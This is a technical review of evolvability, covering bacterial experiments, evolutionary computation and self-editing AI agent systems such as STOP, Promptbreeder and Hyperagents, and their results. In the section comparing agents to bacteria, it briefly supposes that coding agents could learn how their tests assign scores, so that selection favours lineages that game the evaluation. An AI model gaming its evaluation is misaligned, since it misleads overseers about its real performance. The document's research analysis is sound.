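Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. Natural selection can favor it even though nothing in nature records how well an organism's descendants do. A mutation that increases evolvability may give its carrier no advantage, or even a small disadvantage, but it can still spread if the carrier's descendants inherit it and adapt faster than their rivals. Biologists call this second-order selection because it acts on the ability to adapt and not directly on present survival and reproduction.

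A bacterium with a fault in its DNA repair copies its genes with more errors. Most of the errors do harm, but now and then a descendant gets a helpful one. Bacteria usually pass on their whole genome, so the faulty repair gene spreads along with the helpful error. In a species that mixes the genes of two parents, the fault would soon separate from the improvement it had caused.

Evolvability can also depend on how mutations interact. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* explains that one mutation can change how beneficial later ones are, and so affect which adaptations are possible. Whatever the mechanism, selection can favor a more evolvable lineage only if it survives competition with other lineages long enough to produce better descendants.

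### Behind at first, ahead later

Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, studied a case in which selection seems to have favored evolvability. They revived bacteria that had been frozen at generation 500 of a long-running evolution experiment. One type in that sample later took over the population, and the others died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have disappeared in about 350 more generations.

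To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of two clones of each type, 40 in all. The populations evolved separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had originally coexisted. The researchers then picked one bacterium from each population and ran competitions between the winners' descendants and the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants were now about 2.1% fitter on average, though not every one beat every rival.

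The result depended heavily on how long the lineages had to evolve. The winners' first helpful mutations raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, which would still have left the winners about 4.5% behind. Selecting for fitness after one step would therefore have picked the eventual losers, although selecting for the gain in fitness would have picked the winners. Woods and colleagues define evolvability as a lineage's expected increase in fitness over a set time in a given environment. Clade metaproductivity is similar, but it measures the level reached rather than the increase.

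A higher mutation rate did not explain the result, since four sequenced descendants of each type had similar totals of new mutations (16 and 15). Part of the difference came from a regulatory gene called *spoT*, which mutated in 6 of the 20 winner replays and none of the 20 loser replays. When the researchers inserted one of these mutations, it greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect in a loser. The losers had improved quickly at first, but one of their earlier mutations cancelled the benefit of the *spoT* mutation.

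The winners' own early mutation in the same region raised fitness by about 13% in the ancestral strain, so it could spread without second-order selection, and their greater evolvability came with it. The experiment is good evidence that a difference in evolvability can determine which competitors win, but it doesn't show selection increasing evolvability over many steps.

### Bacteria that had to keep changing

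Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, set out to produce that build-up in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of the bacterium makes cellulose and grows as a mat on still liquid, while another makes no cellulose and lives in the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. They grew each lineage for three or six days, looked for colonies of the opposite form, and started the next round from just one of them, so each switch needed a new mutation. If no colony of the opposite form appeared, they replaced the lineage with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving one.

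The experiment lasted three years and used four groups of eight lineages. In one group, a lineage evolved what amounts to a genetic switch. A sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of one regulatory gene became prone to duplication. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra seven letters garbled the rest of the gene and turned cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy turned production off again. Repeated sequences make the copying machinery slip, and each further copy makes another slip more likely. With six copies, this kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as it had been in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere did not rise. Once lineages began switching this way, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

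Short-term selection built much of this mechanism. Before the repeats took over, a series of mutations alternately disabled and restored the gene. Several restored it by increasing its activity, eventually to 30 times the ancestor's level. Each mutation in the series spread because it produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. Higher activity also makes copying slips more likely, so the mutations that increased it also made it easier for the gene to become a switch.

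A follow-up experiment shows more directly what selection between lineages added. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy of the sequence, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next switch and died. Others added two more copies. The resulting three extra copies total 21 letters, a multiple of three, so the gene was readable again. These lineages founded the lines that lasted. Both kinds had reached the required form on the first day, so the difference in their survival appeared only at the next switch. After ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

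Of the other three groups, two evolved faults in DNA repair that raised mutation rates across the genome by factors of 300 and 350, and the third died out at switch 48. Selecting for the ability to change can therefore favour a general increase in variation or a narrow bias towards particular changes. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues found both in self-copying computer programs (*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, 2024). Biased mutations helped the programs readapt to environments their ancestors had met, and higher mutation rates helped them adapt to new ones.

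Barnett and colleagues call their procedure "contrived" because they enforced competition between lineages far more strictly than most natural environments would. They suggest that disease-causing bacteria are an exception, since a host's immune system repeatedly kills lineages that fail to change.

### When short-term selection wins

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, showed how easily selection can fail to favor long-term adaptation. They used self-copying programs that compete and mutate in a simulated world. They first let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When they let the mutation rate itself evolve, it settled far below that value, even in populations that started above it.

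Mutation does harm immediately, but its benefits take longer to appear. Before generation 50, the lowest mutation rate gave the highest fitness, and the rate of 4.6 gave the highest only from about generation 230. In direct contests, programs that never mutated drove otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate to extinction in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations, before the long-term benefits could appear.

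The outcome also depended on whether the programs had to get worse before they could improve. In a simplified world where every small step could help, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. When the programs had to pass through many worse versions to reach a better one, the rates fell far below that value. For a self-editing agent, the equivalent would be a redesign that breaks several tools before it makes them all better.

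### Mutation rates that adapt themselves

The same problem occurs in evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. In a standard method, each solution has its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherit with small changes. Researchers hoped that good rates would spread along with the good solutions they produced, but the rates often shrink towards zero and the search stops. Most mutations are harmful, so the safest way to keep a good score is to change nothing.

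Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, give each mutation rate a group of solutions to alter and then judge the rate by the best change in its group. If *f* is the error that the search tries to reduce, *x* a solution and *x′* its altered copy, the score of rate *k* is

$$\Delta_k = \min_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k}\left(f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\right)$$

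and a lower score is better. Suppose a rate produces ten altered copies, of which nine increase the error by 2 and one reduces it by 5. The average change is an increase of 1.3, so a rate of zero, which changes nothing, looks better on average. By the best change, the first rate scores −5 and easily beats zero.

The method needs no extra evaluations, since the search has to test the altered copies anyway. On standard optimisation problems with 2 to 1,000 variables, it outperformed the other practical methods in almost all cases. Its rates came close to those chosen by a computationally intensive procedure that tested each option by running it 100 generations ahead. But the method tunes only one number, and judging by the best result works less well when scores are noisy, because the largest apparent gain may be luck.

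### Programs that write their own offspring

In autoconstructive evolution, each program both attempts the task and contains the instructions for making its children, so the method of variation evolves along with the solution. Of the older methods, this is the most similar to a self-editing agent.

*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) describes a version called AutoDoG. It chooses parents by their results on the task's test cases, taken one at a time in random order, and does not score how well they reproduce. It needs a rule against copying, because a fairly good program that makes exact copies of itself would soon fill the population and end evolution. AutoDoG therefore has each new program make several trial children, and rejects the program unless the children differ from it and from one another, some by different amounts. A random program replaces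 a rejected one if it passes the same check. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly discards children that can no longer edit code.

The test problem was to write a program that replaces the spaces in a text with line breaks and counts the other characters. AutoDoG solved it in about 5 to 10% of runs, while the best earlier work, which used variation methods designed by people, solved it in about 50%. AutoDoG was still progress, because previous autoconstructive systems had solved only simpler problems. Spector and colleagues compared one successful run of each kind and found that the size of the changes from parent to child varied far more under AutoDoG. The methods of variation had clearly changed during the run, but it is harder to tell from a single run whether they had improved. The researchers also did not know which of AutoDoG's features accounted for its success.

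### Scoring evolvability directly

*Evolvability Search* (Mengistu, Lehman and Clune, 2016) selects directly for evolvability. The method creates and tests 200 offspring of each individual, scores the individual by how many clearly different behaviours they show, and then discards the offspring. Individuals with more varied offspring become the parents of the next generation. The score does not depend on whether any of the behaviours are useful.

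The researchers compared Evolvability Search with two other methods: objective-based search, which rewards progress towards the goal, and novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. One task was to steer a simulated robot through a maze in which heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends. Objective-based search solved it in 3 of 50 runs, Evolvability Search in 49 and novelty search in all 50. The researchers then moved the most evolvable robots from each method to a larger, unfamiliar maze. The offspring of the Evolvability Search robots explored more of it than the offspring of the others, so their extra variety was not specific to the original maze.

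On a second task, making a two-legged robot walk, novelty search produced the robots that walked farthest. Evolvability Search came second, even though its populations were the most evolvable by its own measure, the variety of their offspring.

A population of 250 robots required 50,000 offspring tests in every generation, or 200 per robot. Testing 200 children per candidate parent isn't feasible for a self-editing agent, because a single test can take minutes and cost money. *Evolvability ES (2019)* describes a successor that needs less computation and is designed to work with larger neural networks, but it also rewards variety of behaviour.

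Estimating evolvability from fewer offspring takes less computation but is less reliable. *On selection for evolvability (2016)*, a doctoral thesis, compared an algorithm that selected on such noisy estimates with one that selected for fitness alone. On four standard problems, selecting for evolvability did not give higher long-term fitness at any setting, though it gave more evolvability at some. A version that allocated its samples more carefully did better than the first. The thesis concludes that the approach may suit problems that change over time. The results are discouraging for meta-level selection on a fixed benchmark, where agents usually have only a few tested children.

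### Selected for, or a by-product?

Biologists disagree about whether evolvability spreads because selection favours it or appears as a side effect of something else. Wagner (2022) notes that people have speculated for decades that selection favours evolvability, but with little experimental evidence.

Simulations support both the view that selection favours the ability to adapt and the view that evolvability can rise without pressure to adapt. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes work by Earl and Deem in which simulated proteins could evolve their rates of small and large mutations. Large mutations became dominant when the environment changed faster or more drastically, as the first view predicts. *Evolvability Is Inevitable (2013)* reports a model with no pressure to adapt, in which evolvability still rose because lineages that vary more are more likely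 to reach empty niches and multiply there. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable (2020)* found that novelty search also kept pushing populations towards high evolvability, while the other search methods in the comparison did not.

Part of this disagreement is over words. In the 2013 model, nothing rewards an organism for being better adapted, but evolvable lineages still leave more descendants because they are evolvable. Biologists could call that either a by-product of spreading into niches or selection between lineages.

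The factual dispute is whether selection can assemble a complicated trait whose main benefit comes later. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the *Pseudomonas* experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The follow-up with 32 lineages supports this well, since lineages with more repeats survived and those without them died. But only one of the four original groups evolved the switch, and its early steps spread because they were immediately beneficial. In that group, the switch began as a side effect, and selection between lineages then kept and extended it. It is still unknown how often this happens outside a laboratory.

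### How far the comparison with agents goes

Self-editing agents meet the basic conditions for second-order selection. A child inherits its parent's code, including any better editing tool, so the tool stays with the improvements it helps to make. Lineages in the archive compete for a limited budget. Because nobody can reliably predict what a program will do after it rewrites itself, the system has to test the result. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems (2025)* makes this point about evolving programs in general, where measuring fitness after the change lets better methods of variation emerge.

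The link between a tool and its results weakens when agents borrow from other lineages, as they can in the Mendel Gödel Machine. A poor improver can then benefit from a good one's work. All the agents in a run also usually share one frozen model, which supplies much of their editing skill, so selection can act only on what the scaffold adds.

The biggest difference is that agents make directed edits. A bacterium's mutations occur regardless of what is wrong with it, whereas an agent can read the record of a failed task and try to fix the cause. An agent can therefore make progress with far fewer attempts. It needs to, because a run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with 800 tests creates only about 55 agents, while the *Pseudomonas* group that evolved the switch went through more than 500 recorded mutations. An agent can also plan a change that needs several coordinated edits, which might get it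 past the worse intermediate versions that stopped the programs in Clune and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't infer much from results on random mutation about how fast agents should improve.

The pressure towards doing nothing may carry over better to AI agents. Clade scores and average gain per child both penalise risky changes, so an agent that has learned to make trivial edits could outrank one that occasionally finds a large improvement. Low mutation rates outcompeted useful rates in a similar way. Agents have some protection, because a failed child uses up budget but doesn't destroy its parent.

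Agents also have a designer who decides how they are scored. Natural selection cannot favour a lineage for what it will do later, but an outer loop can estimate a lineage's prospects and protect it while it is still behind. The *Pseudomonas* experiment is closer to this than to nature, since people chose the target, set the deadline and replaced the lineages that failed. The artificial set-up makes the experiment weaker evidence about wild bacteria but more relevant to agents. Unlike the bacteria, a coding agent may be able to work out how its tests assign scores, and selection can then favour lineages that get better at gaming the evaluation.

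## Letting agents rewrite and pass on their improvement procedure

An agent can pass on a better way of making changes only if its children inherit the code that makes the changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, children inherit only part of this code, because the diagnosis prompt is fixed. Other systems put the whole procedure inside the agent, so each child inherits it and can change it again.

A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, writes one round of improvement as

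$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here *X* is whatever changes in round *k*, *ℐ* is the improver and *Φ* is the feedback the improver uses. Self-improvement becomes recursive when *X* includes *ℐ*. Liu and colleagues point out that a series of better and better agents is not enough to show that recursive self-improvement is working, because an improver that never changes can also produce one.

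*Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a design for a self-reproducing agent program, calls the inheritance condition "rule heredity". The program must be able to represent, build and pass on the rules that produce its successor. Those rules stay fixed while the program builds a successor, and any revisions go into that successor. An improver's edit to itself therefore has no effect until the child becomes a parent, so testing the child's task skills can't show whether the edit was good.

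### STOP: an improver that works on its own code

One of the first systems to do this with a language model dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, define an improver *I* as a program that takes a scoring function *u*, a first solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a solution that should score higher:

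$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

Their starting improver was a short Python program. It asked the model for several better versions of *s*, scored them and returned the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also take the place of *s*. It then needs a scoring function for improvers, which the paper calls the meta-utility. This is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces over a set of tasks *D*:

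$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

In each round, the improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve, and the rewrite it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

This method scores an improver more directly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because the score depends on what the improver produces. But it measures how well the improver rewrites ordinary solutions rather than improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that an improver that is good at one tends to be good at the other, but warned that this may not hold.

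The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees ten-bit strings, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, meta-utility on unseen puzzles, averaged across five runs, rose over the first few rounds. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral it fell, although GPT-3.5 had started slightly higher than GPT-4, at 65% against 61%. Only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more.

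The failures show why self-application is risky with a weak model. One strategy GPT-3.5 generated was to replace strings at random in a small share of lines. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's longer code. When most rewrites made things worse, the system could also settle on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended progress. STOP kept one improver at a time and had no archive of earlier ones to return to.

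Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers, which had evolved only on the parity puzzle, on five new tasks. It beat the starting improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. This is early evidence that an improver can learn something general, though it comes from a single hand-picked improver.

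### Promptbreeder: prompts that rewrite prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, applied a similar idea to plain text, also on models that are now obsolete. A task-prompt *P* is an instruction that accompanies a question. A mutation-prompt *M* is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." A third prompt, *H*, tells the model how to rewrite mutation-prompts, and it never changes:

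$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

Each of the 50 members of the population usually holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The system draws two members, compares their scores on batches of 100 training questions, and replaces the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. It picks one of nine ways to alter the copy. Two of these write a new mutation-prompt and immediately apply it to the copy's task-prompt, so the copy's next score reflects how well the new mutation-prompt worked.

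A good mutation-prompt spreads because it is passed on with the task-prompts it has improved, even though the system never selects on the mutation-prompt's own quality. A faulty repair gene spreads in bacteria in much the same way, along with the helpful mutations it causes. After 10% of alterations, the system weakens this link by replacing the current task-prompt with one from another member of the population while leaving the mutation-prompt in place.

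On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model and no worked examples. A rival method that used one fixed mutation-prompt had reached 80.2%. Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so it is hard to attribute the result to the system getting better at writing prompts.

In ablations, removing the rewriting of mutation-prompts usually hurt performance, but varying the initial task-prompts gave the biggest benefit across the mathematics datasets. On a hate-speech classification task with a deliberately vague description, the full system scored 81.6%. A version with a fixed starting prompt and a single mutation-prompt that was never rewritten scored 68.7%, and restoring only the rewriting raised this to 70.4%. Fernando and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can change only the wording of its prompts,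 not the procedure that connects them.

### Hyperagents: one program for both jobs

If a second improver is built to improve the first, the second is itself fixed, and improving it would require a third, and so on. *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised that November) avoids this by putting the task agent and the improver in a single program that can edit all of its own code. Zhang and colleagues call this program a hyperagent.

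The starting program is deliberately crude. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its improver has tools for running shell commands and editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The instruction doesn't mention scores or failures.

Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The outer loop draws a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's improver receives the location of the code, the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. It edits a copy of the whole program, and may change the task agent, the improver or both.
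3. The outer loop gives the child's task agent a few training tasks. If it has some success in every domain, it gets the rest. Otherwise it scores zero on them.
4. If the child runs, it enters the archive with its score.

In the notation used earlier for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that creates a child is *child = parent.modify(parent, archive)*. There is no longer a fixed diagnosis prompt, so the parent has to work out what is wrong.

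A child inherits the code of both parts, including any tools, prompts, memory systems or control logic that its ancestors added. As in the Mendel Gödel Machine, it can also learn from agents outside its own line, because the improver can read the entire archive.

The foundation model, the task data, the evaluator, the number of iterations and a time limit on each iteration stay out of the agents' reach. So does the choice of parents, except in a side experiment. Agent *i* becomes a parent with probability proportional to

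$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where *α_i* is its score, *α_mid* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n_i* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores exactly *α_mid* and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores ten percentage points more and has two children gets 0.24, so the loop is about half as likely to pick it.

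The paper describes this rule as favouring agents that "generate strong descendants", but the formula includes the number of children and not their scores. An agent with two excellent children receives the same penalty as one with two useless ones. Hyperagents therefore lets agents change their improvement procedure and pass it on, but doesn't select directly for the ability to improve.

### Results in paper review, robotics and coding

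Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system five times. In the main experiment, each run lasted 100 iterations and covered two domains at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that determines which behaviour a simulated four-legged robot learns. Agents practised on a walking task, and in the held-out test they had to write a reward that would get the robot's torso as high as possible.

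The table gives median held-out scores, with 95% intervals in brackets. With only five runs, such an interval roughly spans the scores from the worst run to the best.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
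| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the part of that gain that reflects better reviewing is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The starting agent scored zero because of its answer format, so its score doesn't measure how well the model judged papers. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half of the papers had actually been accepted. Random guesses in the correct format would therefore score about 0.5.

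Some of the gain does seem to come from better reviewing. In one run, an early agent prompted the model to be "rigorous and critical", which gave unreliable results. A later agent had the model fill in a checklist of weaknesses and then apply explicit rules for accepting or rejecting papers. The best agents also beat the human-designed reviewer from an earlier system, the AI Scientist-v2, by eight papers out of 100, though every run used the same 100 papers. The score measures agreement with past decisions, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the model had memorized some of those decisions from its training data.

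The robotics result has less of this problem, because the starting agent sometimes produced a working reward. The obvious reward for torso height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump. These rewards have to allow for the robot crouching first, which briefly lowers the torso. Early agents often wrote rewards that used variables the simulator didn't have, and one of the most useful changes was a written guide to the available variables.

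Hyperagents had a higher median than its closest rival, the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, in both comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant. Five runs are too few to settle whether a real difference exists. Even a tie would be useful, because people had to write the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement instructions, while Hyperagents wrote its own. The results support the claim that Hyperagents can replace this human work, but not that it does the work better.

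Results on coding were similar. On the Polyglot benchmark, with the same models and 80 iterations as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380) on the training tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280) on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.380 and 0.307, so making the diagnosis step editable brought no visible benefit in coding, where people had already written a good one.

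### What happens when the improver can't change

In the frozen-improver version, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run, the starting agent writes every child. It tests whether Hyperagents owes its success to changes in the improver or just to 100 rounds of editing the task agent. The full system did significantly better in both domains. (A version without an archive also did poorly.)

In paper review, the frozen improver's median score was still 0.0 after 100 iterations. In most runs it had not fixed the output format, which a programmer could do quickly after seeing an error log. Its instruction never told it to look at the test results, and it could not rewrite that instruction. The comparison therefore shows mostly that the full system fixed the format and the frozen one usually did not. It can't show how much a changing improver helps after that.

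The robotics comparison is the better test. There, the fixed improver raised the score from 0.060 to 0.213, and the full system reached 0.372, with intervals that don't overlap. About half of the gain therefore came from editing the task agent with a fixed improver, and the rest from letting the improver change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's own comparison run in coding, the fixed improver produced most of the gain. One likely reason is that its improver started with a detailed, human-written diagnosis prompt, which left less room for improvement.

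An improver that changes may also use more computing power. Zhang and colleagues count iterations, not computing power, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per iteration as long as it stays within the time limit. They leave a comparison at equal computing power to future work. Some of the improver's apparent skill could come from using more computation.

### Measuring an improver with imp@k

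To measure an improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver starts from a task agent *A* and may generate up to *k* new task agents, from *A* itself or from its descendants. The measure is the gain from *A* to the best of them:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max(S_1, S_2, \dots, S_k) - S_A$$

*S_A* is *A*'s score, and *S₁* to *S_k* are the new agents' scores on the same tasks. If *A* solves 20% of the tasks and the best of 50 new agents solves 45%, then imp@50 is 0.25. In practice, the researchers pick the best agent by its score on validation tasks and measure the gain on separate test tasks, so that they don't pick an agent because of a lucky test score.

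The improver stays frozen throughout the measurement, so imp@k isolates its skill at improving task agents but does not measure its skill at improving improvers. The measure also treats a gain from 0.7 to 0.8 as equal to one from 0.0 to 0.1, although the first is usually much harder. The comparison is therefore fair only when improvers start from equally good task agents.

The researchers used it to test whether improvers that evolved on paper review and robotics could help in a domain they had never seen. The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems by giving each solution one of four marks. The score is the share of marks that match a human expert's.

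From each of the five earlier runs, they chose one agent to transfer. They picked it by its growth score, which resembles the gain per child in MetaSkill-Evolve but covers all later generations:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} 0.6^{\,d_j}\,(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of agent *i*'s descendants, *α* is an agent's score, and *d_j* is the number of generations between *i* and its descendant *j*. Gains in later generations count for less. Suppose an agent has one child that scores 10 points more than it does, another that scores 5 points less, and a grandchild that scores 20 points more. The weighted gains are 6, −3 and 7.2, and the growth score is their average, 3.4. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

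This is lineage-based selection, but it happened once, after the runs had finished. The paper doesn't compare the selected agents with agents chosen by their own scores, so the experiment can't show that selecting by growth score produces better improvers than a simpler rule would.

### Moving the improver without the task agent

The first version of the paper transferred each chosen agent whole, with both its task agent and its improver, so the benefit could have come from the task agent rather than the improver. For example, an evolved task agent has more reliable code for reading and formatting answers, which would help in any domain.

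In the November revision, the researchers answer this objection by transferring the improver and the task agent separately. They wrote out each transferred agent as the chain of code changes that had produced it. To transfer only one part, they deleted every change to the other. They then ran 50 iterations of each combination.

| What moved | imp@50 in the five runs, lowest first | Median |
|---|---|---|
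| Neither part | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The improver alone accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The worst run with only the improver reached 0.55, while the best run with neither part reached 0.13. If the improver made no difference, all five runs with it would beat all five runs with neither part only about once in 250 times. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, transferred in the same way, had an imp@50 close to zero. These results are the paper's clearest evidence that a run can produce a better improver and that the improvement is not tied to one kind of task.

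The improver may still have learned something fairly narrow, because the starting grader, like the starting paper reviewer, scored 0.0 due to its output format. The prompt of one evolved grader includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks and another 35% deserve none. If that is right, a grader that gave every solution full marks in the right format would score about 0.35, which is more than half of the improver's gain. The way the researchers picked agents could add to this effect. Repairing the format gave the largest single jump available in the earlier runs, so the growth score may have favoured agents whose improvers were good at that repair.

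Noticing that every answer fails for the same trivial reason and fixing it is a real skill, which the starting improver lacked even with 50 attempts, but it can improve a grader only so far. Starting from a grader that already works is a harder test, and the paper includes one such run. A transferred improver raised an existing human-designed grader from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark over 200 further iterations, but the paper has no matching run with the original improver.

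### What the improvers added to themselves

Zhang and colleagues also read through the code to see how the improvers had changed. Nobody had asked for any particular feature, and several of those that appeared would be familiar to a software engineer:

- **Reading the test results.** One improver gained a function that opens the ten most recent result files, counts successes and failures, and puts a summary into its own instructions.
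- **Performance tracking.** Another recorded the score of every generation and compared the average of the latest five with that of the five before, to see whether the run was still making progress.
- **Persistent memory.** A file kept notes for later generations. One note recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced at 61%. The plan was to combine them.
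- **Bias checks.** Code that counted how often each answer appeared gave a warning when one answer dominated. In one case it flagged a reviewer that accepted 99% of papers, and after the correction accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.
- **Planning by remaining budget.** With more than five iterations left, the improver's instructions suggested fundamental changes. With two or fewer, they suggested bug fixes and cautious adjustments.

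An edit in generation 65 that was meant to make the reviewer less harsh went too far. The generation 66 reviewer accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Notes in the memory file recorded the likely cause, and the next edit restored strict criteria for rejection. Without those notes, a later improver would have had to work out the mistake from the raw results.

The transfer experiment shows that the evolved improvers work better as a whole, but it doesn't show which additions matter. No run tested them without the memory or the tracker. A feature can look impressive in the code and do nothing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's repair step did. The budget planner, for instance, only adds a few lines of advice to a prompt, and the model may ignore them.

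The simplest explanation for much of the gain is the first item on the list, reading the results, which lets an improver see what is failing. The starting improver was not told to do this, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's human-written diagnosis prompt had included such records from the beginning. If this explanation is right, the improvers mostly rediscovered what engineers already knew, which would also fit the near tie with the hand-customised system.

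### A second test, with the top layer frozen

An independent system helps show whether the benefit of an editable improver depends on the details of Hyperagents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses three layers instead of one self-editing program. The bottom layer is the scaffold that plays a set of text-based games. An "evolver" above it rewrites the scaffold, and a "meta-evolver" at the top rewrites the evolver's strategy, but nothing can rewrite the meta-evolver. All three layers use the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

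Each run lasted five iterations. The table shows average progress through each game as a percentage, with the meta-evolver switched off and on.

| Game | Starting scaffold | Meta-evolver off | Meta-evolver on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Rewriting the evolver helped in the first four games, though by very different amounts. An unchanging evolver achieved nearly all of the gain in BabyAI but only about a quarter of it in TextWorld. NLE, the hardest game, was too difficult for the model regardless of the scaffold, and without any successes to learn from, neither layer had useful feedback.

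These scores come from the tasks the scaffolds evolved on, with new random starting conditions. Zhou also held back a fifth of the tasks in three groups of puzzles from another game, BabaIsAI. The meta-evolver made little difference on these held-out tasks. Scores were 0.98 with it and 1.00 without it in the first group, 1.00 and 0.96 in the second, and 0.36 and 0.34 in the third. The first two groups left almost no room for improvement, so only the third could have shown a clear benefit, and its scores varied widely from task to task.

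The meta-evolver can also change more than Hyperagents' improver can, because the strategy it rewrites includes the rules for choosing which scaffold to build on and which to submit at the end. Some of its advantage may therefore come from choosing better among scaffolds rather than writing better ones. A swap test that gave the old and new evolvers the same selection rules would separate the two effects.

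## Keeping weaker agents as a source of later gains

The best-scoring agent isn't always the best one to modify next. If the outer loop always builds on the latest agent, any bad edit carries over to every later version, and later edits have to repair the damage before they can improve the agent further. Always building on the highest scorer avoids this, but it rules out changes that lower the score before they raise it. For example, suppose an agent gains a tool for editing single lines while its prompt still explains the old tool. Its score may drop until a later edit fixes the prompt, and a loop that builds only on the top scorer never makes that edit.

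An archive avoids both problems by keeping every agent that still works. Some of the weaker agents are stepping stones, meaning that they lead to better ones. Nobody can reliably identify these in advance, so the outer loop keeps all the working agents and gives each some chance of becoming a parent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents, one created at iteration 4 and the other at iteration 56. The outer loop still built on both, and Zhang and colleagues report that this led to an agent that outperformed all its predecessors. Scores in this line rose from 20.0% for the original agent to 50.0% for the best one. One change along the way made the agent check that its patch altered source code and not only tests, and retry if it didn't.

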